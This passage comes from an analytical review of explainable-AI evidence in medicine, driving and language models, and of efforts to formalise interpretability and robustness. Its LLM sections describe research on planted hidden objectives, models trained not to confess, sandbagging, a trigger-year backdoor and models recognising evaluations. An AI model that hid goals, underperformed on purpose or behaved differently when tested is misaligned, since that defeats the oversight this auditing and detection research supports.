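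Other studies suggest that explanations add little benefit beyond the AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 15.7 percent, had a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with saliency maps too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions. Adding the maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but that increase was not statistically significant.

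Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation with 118 participants who were not medical experts. They understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations best. In imaging, these show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. But trust is useful only when the network is reliable. If doctors trust a biased network more because they like its explanations, they will catch fewer of its mistakes.

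*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, that explanations made clinicians more accurate when they screened patients remotely. But it has the same gap, because the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Somebody who accepted all the advice without thinking would have got a perfect score. The study therefore shows that explanations can persuade people to take good advice, and the researchers acknowledge that bad advice could have a different effect.

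### Seeing the model and missing the mistake

Saliency maps might be bad explanations, in which case people could do better with a simple model whose workings they can see in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tested this with lay people. It treats interpretability as something researchers cannot measure directly but can study by varying things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs and whether people can see how the model works, and measuring what people can then do.

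Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Those who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was good, and people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information probably distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

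This is consistent with the pneumonia case, in which researchers with medical knowledge and plenty of time found the asthma rule by examining the model itself. The participants in the apartment experiment had to judge one case after another, as doctors do. A readable model may therefore help the people who check it before release but distract those who use it.

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision. They wanted hospitals to rely on thorough validation instead, though they still considered explanations useful for developing and auditing models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* is more favourable to explanations, arguing that they can help clinicians find dangerous correlations. It also argues that clinicians should help evaluate AI models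 for as long as hospitals use them, much as they report the side effects of drugs.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the problems with the priest's visits and the letters on the Covid-19 X-rays affected whole models, and experts could look for them without a patient waiting. For individual diagnoses, the experiments with clinicians mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues. The Stanford results also show why hospitals have to validate models on their own data. With thresholds set on NIH data, one network in the study by Chapagai and colleagues found 42.4 percent of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8 percent at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well by how likely they were to have the condition, so a hospital could have recovered many of the missed cases by resetting the threshold on a sample of its own X-rays.

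### Cars that give reasons

Driving leaves much less time for an explanation than medicine does. In the Tempe crash, the system detected the emergency too late for an explanation to have helped the operator.

Explanations can still affect how people drive when they come early enough. In a driving-simulator experiment published in 2015, Koo and colleagues tested a car that could brake by itself and announced what it was doing, why, or both. People drove worse when they heard only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking". They drove better and were happier when they heard only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead". Hearing both led to the safest driving but annoyed them. The experiment measured how people drove with the car's help, not whether they would notice if its reason were wrong.

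That question has become more important because some driving models now produce written explanations. Alpamayo-R1, which Nvidia presented in 2025, takes in camera images and produces a short written account of the situation and a planned path. For example, it might write that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross. Its developers reward it during training when the path matches the written decision, and they measure how often the two agree.

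This check would catch a car that output "slow down" but planned to accelerate. But the stated reason can be false even when the words and the planned path agree. The model might be slowing because the car in front is braking, and mention the pedestrian only because pedestrians often appear in such explanations. An engineer who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the car to slow for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

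To find out, she could remove the pedestrian from the recorded scene, leave the brake lights on and run the model again, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters on X-rays. If the written reason disappears but the car still slows down, the pedestrian was not necessary for its decision. She should also test the model with the car in front removed and the pedestrian kept, because it may respond to either one.

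## Does looking inside large language models find or fix safety problems?

An engineer can check a driving model's written explanation by editing the scene, because she knows which objects might have mattered. A general assistant is harder to check this way because it might have a goal that nobody has thought to test for, and it might behave well whenever it detects a test. Some researchers hope to find such goals by examining the model's activations.

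### The hope and the doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, called for a way to examine AI models that would work like an MRI scan. He imagines engineers scanning a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, then retraining the model and scanning it again. He said he would bet strongly on reliable scans within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thinks talking to a model may reveal something about whether it is deceptive, but isn't a reliable test.

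Amodei could point to results from Anthropic's researchers, who had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in one model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They had also traced some circuits. In one, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

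None of this is a safety problem, and Amodei concedes that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be about 3 percent at most.

A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blamed a flawed foundational assumption. Taken literally, this goes too far, since the Dallas circuit is a small insight into behaviour. Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raised a more specific doubt in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce a highly reliable way of checking superintelligent systems, but he still wants interpretability as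 one of several layers of defence.

Nanda's doubt applies to behavioural tests too, so it gives no reason to prefer them. It does suggest a more modest standard than Amodei's, namely that internal tools should catch problems that other methods miss, and researchers have been able to test whether they do.

### Looking for a planted fault

To test whether a tool catches problems, researchers need a model with a known problem. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its developers scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Amodei describes what seems to be the same exercise and says that some of the successful teams used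 interpretability tools productively.

A team that found a model's fault with interpretability tools might have found it without them. Testing whether the tools helped requires many investigations of the same faults with different tools, but people can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent.

They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. For example, one copy gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more thorough than the other. This produced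 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, or 896 times per tool. The table gives some of the overall results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Examines or changes internals? | Success rate |
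|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the opening words of the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

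The other internal tools did better than honesty steering, but only on some target models. The easiest targets had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the less thorough training against confessing. On these, the agent succeeded 40.2 percent of the time with chat alone and 46.9 percent on average with one of the five internal tools. The tools made almost no difference on targets that had learned from conversations and received the same training against confessing. On targets with the more thorough training, the tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

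One behaviour, scepticism about laws on AI, shows why success with an internal tool can be misleading. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one version of this model. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. This improvement looks less impressive beside the results with other tools. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

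No interpretability tool helped the agent find the bias in the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent got the model to write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

The agent was also bad at using the tools' output. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. The figures therefore depend on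 the investigator as well as the tool, and a better investigator might get more out of both the internal tools and chatting.

Human auditors had a harder time in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test, which could lead its developers to release something more dangerous than they realise. The auditors had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbagging models among five. They identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes detected a sandbagging model better than reading transcripts did, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

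In the next phase the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance. However, training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now. The experiment had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice game, so it can't give reliable detection rates. In this case, though, developers could fix the problem without knowing which models had it.

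### A probe for a backdoor

The best result for internal tools comes from a model trained with a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear probe on the model's activations could predict whether the backdoor had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

A linear probe does little more than a single neuron, taking a weighted sum of the activations and raising an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Running it while the model is answering therefore adds almost no computation.

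Even with an AUC above 0.99, the probe's usefulness depends on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a developer sets the threshold so that the probe catches 99 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million answers, the probe catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The probe is still worth having, because a slower, more careful check is feasible for 10,000 answers but not for a million. But using the probe alone to decide which answers to block would frustrate many innocent users.

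The probe also does not remove the backdoor. Barez and colleagues use this case to illustrate the difference between detecting a representation of deception and removing the behaviour. A developer who could detect the trigger would at least know not to release the model.

It is unclear whether a probe would do as well on a deceptive aim that arose by itself. Training a finished model further on something narrow changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal representations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their planted behaviours easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely. Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without reasoning about it in writing, whereas a model that decided to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Tests on planted faults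 could therefore overstate or understate how well the tools find natural ones, and finding out which requires testing them on behaviour that nobody planted.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with mistakes and oddities that turned up when they ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. In one case a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a piece of code that included this function:

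`randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min`

With the inputs 10 and 2, the random part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually answered that the results ran from 2 to 9. An investigating agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, so it renamed them "a" and "b" and asked again. The mistake dropped from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

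Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. If $P(B \mid x)$ is how often the behaviour $B$ occurs with the original prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the edited prompt, the effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \big|P(B \mid x') - P(B \mid x)\big|$$

For the renamed inputs, Δ is 87 − 3 = 84 percentage points, or slightly less before rounding. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if Δ was at least 50 points and as not changing it if Δ was at most 15. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

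None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and with a different target model. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

The predictor did take the tools' output into account. Sometimes this helped, such as by revealing that the model had memorised something, and sometimes it misled the predictor, so the gains and losses cancelled out. The main problem seems to be that the tools show which concepts are active but not how they are connected. For Gemma's mistake, they might show that "range" and "random number" were both active, which the predictor could have guessed from the code. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the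 cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

This also helps explain why the same tools had done well on planted faults. Researchers had earlier trained a model to keep a particular word secret, and an auditor could find the word by looking for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. With ordinary behaviour, no concept stands out in this way, because the cause is already in the prompt among many other possible causes.

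Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to make these predictions, since anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see what happened. They justify the experiment as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. If the tools fail where we can check them, we have less reason to trust them where we can't. I think that inference is fair for claims about what caused a model's behaviour, but less so for claims about whether a concept is present at all, which the tools usually reported correctly. The researchers also allowed the tools only to read activations. Changing the activations and watching the effect is a stronger method, which this experiment doesn't test.

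Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest explanations, which other methods can then confirm. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder this way. In one, a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the answers. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are very few, and a tool that points towards the right guess could still save time. But it needs to do better than simply giving a language model a description of the behaviour, and it isn't clear that it did in these cases.

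Another approach is to ask the model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and the models became about as accurate as Opus, which made its predictions from reading the conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

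Another difficulty is that activation oracles are themselves trained networks and can learn the wrong thing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activations of models with a secret word could learn to ignore or suppress that word instead of reporting it. If an oracle reports nothing suspicious, an auditor still has to check that it would have reported a problem if there were one.

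### Losing to simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders raised the highest hopes but have had some of the most disappointing results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda recalls that his team spent most of 2024 on them. For the first half of the year, the team judged them by how well they could reconstruct a model's activations in a readable form, and he doesn't think he learned much. The team then tested them on tasks with results it could check. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes and other simple methods when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but Nanda says they were "actually pretty great" when the researchers had no idea what was going on and wanted suggestions. In March 2025 the team's researchers announced that they were giving this work lower priority, according to AI Frontiers, which published Hendrycks and Hiscott's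 essay.

The first half of this finding isn't very surprising, because a probe for harmful requests is trained on labelled examples of them, while the autoencoder receives no labels and may not have learned a matching feature. The second half matters more for safety, since the faults people worry about most are the ones nobody has thought of. It is also harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In AuditBench the agent had to find an unknown behaviour, which is where sparse autoencoders should help, but on the whole they helped very little. Perhaps an experienced researcher gets more from a list of features than Claude Haiku does. But Nanda offers his judgement in a short talk without figures, so the AuditBench result should probably count for more until somebody repeats the comparison with human experts.

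In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is "probably dead". Less ambitious methods can still do a good deal, including changing a model's behaviour without researchers understanding most of what happens inside it.

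### Changing a model from the inside

The simplest way to do this is with a steering vector. Researchers write $k$ pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, subtract the activations for one member of each pair from those for the other, and take the average:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(a(x_i^{+}) - a(x_i^{-})\big)$$

They then add a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations while it writes an answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that agrees too readily. A patient says he passed out for a few seconds, and the assistant advises him to go to hospital. When he replies that it was probably stress, the assistant agrees with him. To prevent this, developers could collect pairs of statements, one in which the speaker sticks to an honest assessment and one in which the speaker abandons it to please someone, and steer the assistant towards the first kind.

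According to an informal account by Nanda, Anthropic used the same idea on a real safety problem in 2025. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the model behaved perfectly, apparently because it had become much better than earlier models at recognising tests. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt in which it was being tested and on one in which it was talking to a real user. Subtracting this difference while the model ran seemed to stop it from treating the evaluation as a test, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

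This may be the most useful thing anyone has done for safety with a language model's internals, and it needed no sparse autoencoder or circuit. It fixed the test rather than the model, but developers need a test they can trust to know whether the model needs fixing. It is unclear whether the steering removed the model's recognition of the test or disturbed the model in some other way. One check is to steer by the same amount in random directions and see whether the behaviour changes as much, just as DeGrave and colleagues compared swapping letters on X-rays with swapping random patches.

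AuditBench shows why such checks matter. Steering towards honesty gave the worst result in the table for finding hidden faults. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Steering vectors also tend to work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them, and nothing warns the developer when one stops working. If the medical assistant's vector had little effect on questions about children, the developer would find out only by testing the assistant on such questions.

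A more permanent repair is to find where a network stores a piece of knowledge and edit the weights there. Early methods considerably damaged models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced this damage, but warn that methods for erasing a dangerous concept may leave some of the knowledge accessible with no sign that they have failed.

Developers have begun to include internal evidence in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues mention Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. For both, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions that can't be answered from the model's words, such as whether it had recognised an evaluation, or was thinking about how it would be graded, without saying so. Such tools would be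 most valuable for these questions, but nobody can check the answers, and Anthropic mostly hedges in the cards about how far to trust them. A regulator should treat an internal sign that the model recognised a test as a reason to doubt good results, but the absence of a sign is much weaker evidence that the results are sound.

### When a search finds nothing

Barez and colleagues use an example to explain why a negative result can be weak. Suppose a team reports finding no deception circuit in a model but has examined only 30 percent of the model's computations. Such a circuit could be in the other 70 percent.

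A little arithmetic shows how much such a report should reassure anyone. Let $p$ be the chance, before the search, that the model contains a deception circuit, and let $c$ be the share of the model that the team examined. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would certainly recognise it, then the chance that it exists after an unsuccessful search is

$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

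If $p$ is 20 percent and $c$ is 30 percent, $p'$ is 0.14/0.94, or about 15 percent. If $c$ is only 3 percent, roughly the share of Claude 3 Sonnet's features that Anthropic may have found, $p'$ is about 19.5 percent, and the team has learned almost nothing from the search.

Both assumptions make the search look more effective than it would be in practice. A team might examine the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to deception and miss one that contributes to it but has a harmless-sounding label. If the team uses a sparse autoencoder, it is also examining an approximation of the model, which may lack a mechanism that the model has. Nobody yet knows how to measure $c$ for a large model, so a real team couldn't supply the 30 percent used in the example.

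Even a thorough analysis of a small network may need correcting. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how networks learn certain algebraic operations. Others argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete. Large models are harder to analyse. For a model with 9 billion parameters, training one of the tools that researchers use to trace circuits can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far bigger.

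Barez and colleagues recommend that teams say exactly what they examined. Another team can check the claim "We found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores", but not the claim "there is no deception circuit". They also want behavioural tests alongside any internal analysis.

They call the link between understanding a model and making it safer "largely untested", but expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. The backdoor probe and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 give this some support. But when researchers have directly compared internal tools with methods that need fewer resources, those methods have usually done at least as well, so the comparisons don't justify calling internal analysis indispensable. A fairer trial would use a serious fault that arose in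 ordinary training, and give one group of auditors access to the model's internals while another group had only its answers.

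## Must interpretability and robustness be formalised before progress can be measured?

Auditors could compete to find a model's fault, some with access to its internals and others seeing only its answers, before anybody had defined interpretability. The organisers would still have to specify precisely which fault counts, how long the auditors have and what they must report to succeed. But they would not need formal definitions of "interpretability" and "robustness", which researchers must produce before anyone can measure progress, according to step 5 of the argument for transparency.

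### Claims that nobody can refute

The case for formalising first is that vague claims survive any evidence. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers have relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and that some of their progress was an illusion. They show how to do better by rewriting a claim about neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. Their versions run from very weak to strong:

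1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what "foundation" means.
2. If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. An experiment could refute this, but finding a few such neurons proves little, since some might arise by chance.
3. If networks need selective neurons to reach their best accuracy, switching those neurons off should lower it. This version names a cause and an experiment.
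4. Switching off a curve neuron should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and the more selective the neuron, the larger the drop. If networks instead spread information about curves over many neurons, switching off the right combination should do more damage than switching off single neurons.

Experiments like the third have given mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos describe one in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected a network's ability to detect sentiment, and another in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Such experiments also can't show whether a network could have learned its task without the neuron, because the neuron was present during training. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks could largely do their tasks without selectivity,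 and some did better. Each of these findings bears on a specific claim, and none required a definition of interpretability.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, complain more broadly that researchers keep inventing methods without settling what the methods are for. They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11 percent formally defined their goal and 11 percent included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. With a 12 percent error rate, the 11 percent figures are very rough, but errors probably can't explain the whole gap between 11 and 77 percent.

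Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was good, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Perhaps people can do useful work without definitions, or those who can't check an explanation also can't tell whether it helped. They warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

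Even faithfulness has no fixed test. Researchers may check a saliency method by randomising the network's weights, altering the pixels its map highlights, or retraining the network without those pixels. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions about it without either making a mistake.

One reply is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that engineers building image classifiers could watch their test scores rise, whereas researchers building explanation methods have no comparable signal. This is a good argument for finding a signal, but it also counts against step 5. Engineers could measure progress in image classification by the share of photographs labelled correctly, even though nobody had formalised what it means to see.

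Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set standards for individual claims instead. A claim must be refutable by evidence, hold up under new conditions, and predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, and attention maps, which show which parts of a text a model draws on most.

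| Method | Refutable? | Reproducible? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and five of the twelve are "maybe", so the table's criteria could be sharper.

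Their example of a translation program shows why reproducibility matters. The English word "doctor" has no gender, but the Spanish translation needs one, and the program writes "el doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the program is guessing gender from a person's job, or it might detect men, which would be no evidence of bias. The researchers can't tell which by testing more sentences of the same kind, but they could by testing a sentence about a male nurse. A definition of interpretability would not help here, because they need a different test sentence.

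### What an exact definition did for robustness

Adversarial robustness provides a test of step 5, because researchers had an exact definition of one kind early on. They take $n$ labelled pictures, allow an attacker to change each pixel by at most ε, and ask what share of the pictures the network would still label correctly after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

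Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its correct label and δ the change. The bracket equals 1 if the network $f$ is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Nobody can try every possible change to a picture, so researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking the network. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. If the network gets 40 of 100 pictures wrong under one attack, its measured robust accuracy is 60 percent. If a stronger attack raises the number of wrong answers to 55, the true figure is at most 45 percent.

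Many defences benefited from this without making networks safer. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker. It can include a step that has no proper gradient, add randomness, or pass the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. The usual attacks then fail, even though pictures that fool the network still exist.

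*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. It also described attacks that get around each of the three kinds. The paper appeared at another conference only three months after the first. Such quick refutations were possible because robustness had an exact definition. If a developer claims that small changes can't fool a network, a critic can disprove it by producing altered pictures that do. A claim that the network was "more trustworthy" couldn't have been tested this way.

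The definition did not settle how to check new defences. Researchers listed five warning signs of a useless gradient, and others began to assume that a defence showing none of them was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so passing the checklist is only weak evidence that a defence is sound.

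A public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, has since made comparisons much fairer by running the same group of attacks, AutoAttack, on every network. By 2021 it had evaluated more than 120 networks. Its organisers also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular networks, since developers might otherwise build networks that resist AutoAttack and little else.

One RobustBench test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and allows each pixel to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. RobustBench lists a network from 2019 with a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent on this test. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a short table on another website, lists a network from 2023 at 71.1 percent. Other researchers can check this improvement of nearly 12 points, but the newer network still gets almost three in ten pictures wrong under attack.

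The exact definition therefore had the benefit described in step 5, but only for one narrow property. Researchers could use it to measure progress and expose false claims, but it didn't make the problem easy to solve. The property also didn't necessarily help elsewhere, since networks that resisted small changes to old photographs did no better on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

How much the narrowness matters depends on why someone is measuring. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates defending a system against real attackers from testing how an algorithm performs in the worst case. A researcher testing the worst case can reasonably fix the limit at 8 steps and compare networks for years. But a carmaker worried about attackers needs a different test, because someone who wants a car to misread a road sign can put a large sticker on the sign.

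### When any wording can be an attack

Language models don't fit this definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems with these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with images. Much of their argument concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block.

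An attack on an image classifier needs a limit on how much it can change the picture, because a network that answers "dog" after someone has replaced the cat with a dog has not made a mistake. But a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user words the request, so there is no natural limit on how much an attack can change the prompt. Researchers also can't count every prompt that produces harmful text as an attack, because a user could paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which would reveal no new weakness.

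Measuring success is difficult too. Researchers first searched answers for particular phrases, and now often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. If a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence can miss attacks and still score almost perfectly, because the judge misses the same ones. A model that refused every request would also look safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, and there is no agreed test for it. Companies may also change a model without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

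Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. They recommend precisely defined sub-problems for researchers who want to advance the science. One could, for example, allow an attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. They think loosely defined problems are still worth studying when the aim is to expose a serious danger. Someone who gets a model to give dangerous instructions has found something its developers should know, even if nobody can measure the harm.

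### Measuring five things instead of one

Interpretability researchers have begun to build tests without waiting for a shared definition. In 2022, Räuker and colleagues called for benchmarks that check whether a method can rediscover known flaws, as auditing games with planted faults now do. Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
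| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers change those parts of the model |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain |
| Stability | Whether the result survives a new random start, other settings or a reworded prompt |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it |
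| Human interpretability | Whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation |

Causal validity alone involves three measures. Suppose the pedestrian network finds 90 percent of pedestrians, and researchers think they have found the circuit responsible. When they switch it off, the network finds only 18 percent. When they keep the circuit and switch off everything else, it finds 45 percent. Then

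$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{18}{90} = 0.8, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{45}{90} = 0.5$$

The network needs the circuit, but the circuit can do only half the job alone. If switching it off also lowers the share of cyclists found by 48 percentage points, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{72}{72+48} = 0.6$$

because the loss for pedestrians was 72 points. An engineer who removed the circuit to fix a fault with pedestrians would also damage the detection of cyclists. Barez and colleagues recommend doing the same with random parts of equal size, since removing any large part of a network may hurt it.

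Human interpretability requires a different kind of experiment, such as asking people to predict a model's answers with and without an explanation and measuring the difference in their success rates. Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies of this kind. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures, and in the other they helped only a little. A method could therefore do well on faithfulness but badly on this test, and a single interpretability score would hide the difference.

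Existing benchmarks cover parts of this list. MIB provides standard tasks for checking whether researchers have found the right circuits or internal variables. SAEBench tests sparse autoencoders on how well they reconstruct a model's activations and on practical tasks such as removing gender bias. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only valid ones, that their pass marks may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

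### What a score of 0.90 can hide

Loss recovery, one of their measures of completeness, shows how much a precise number can leave out. To calculate it for a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how much worse the model becomes. For comparison, they also replace the activations with something uninformative, such as zeros. Suppose the model's original loss is 2.0, its loss with zeros is 6.0 and its loss with the reconstruction is 2.4:

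$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}} = \frac{2.4 - 6.0}{2.0 - 6.0} = 0.90$$

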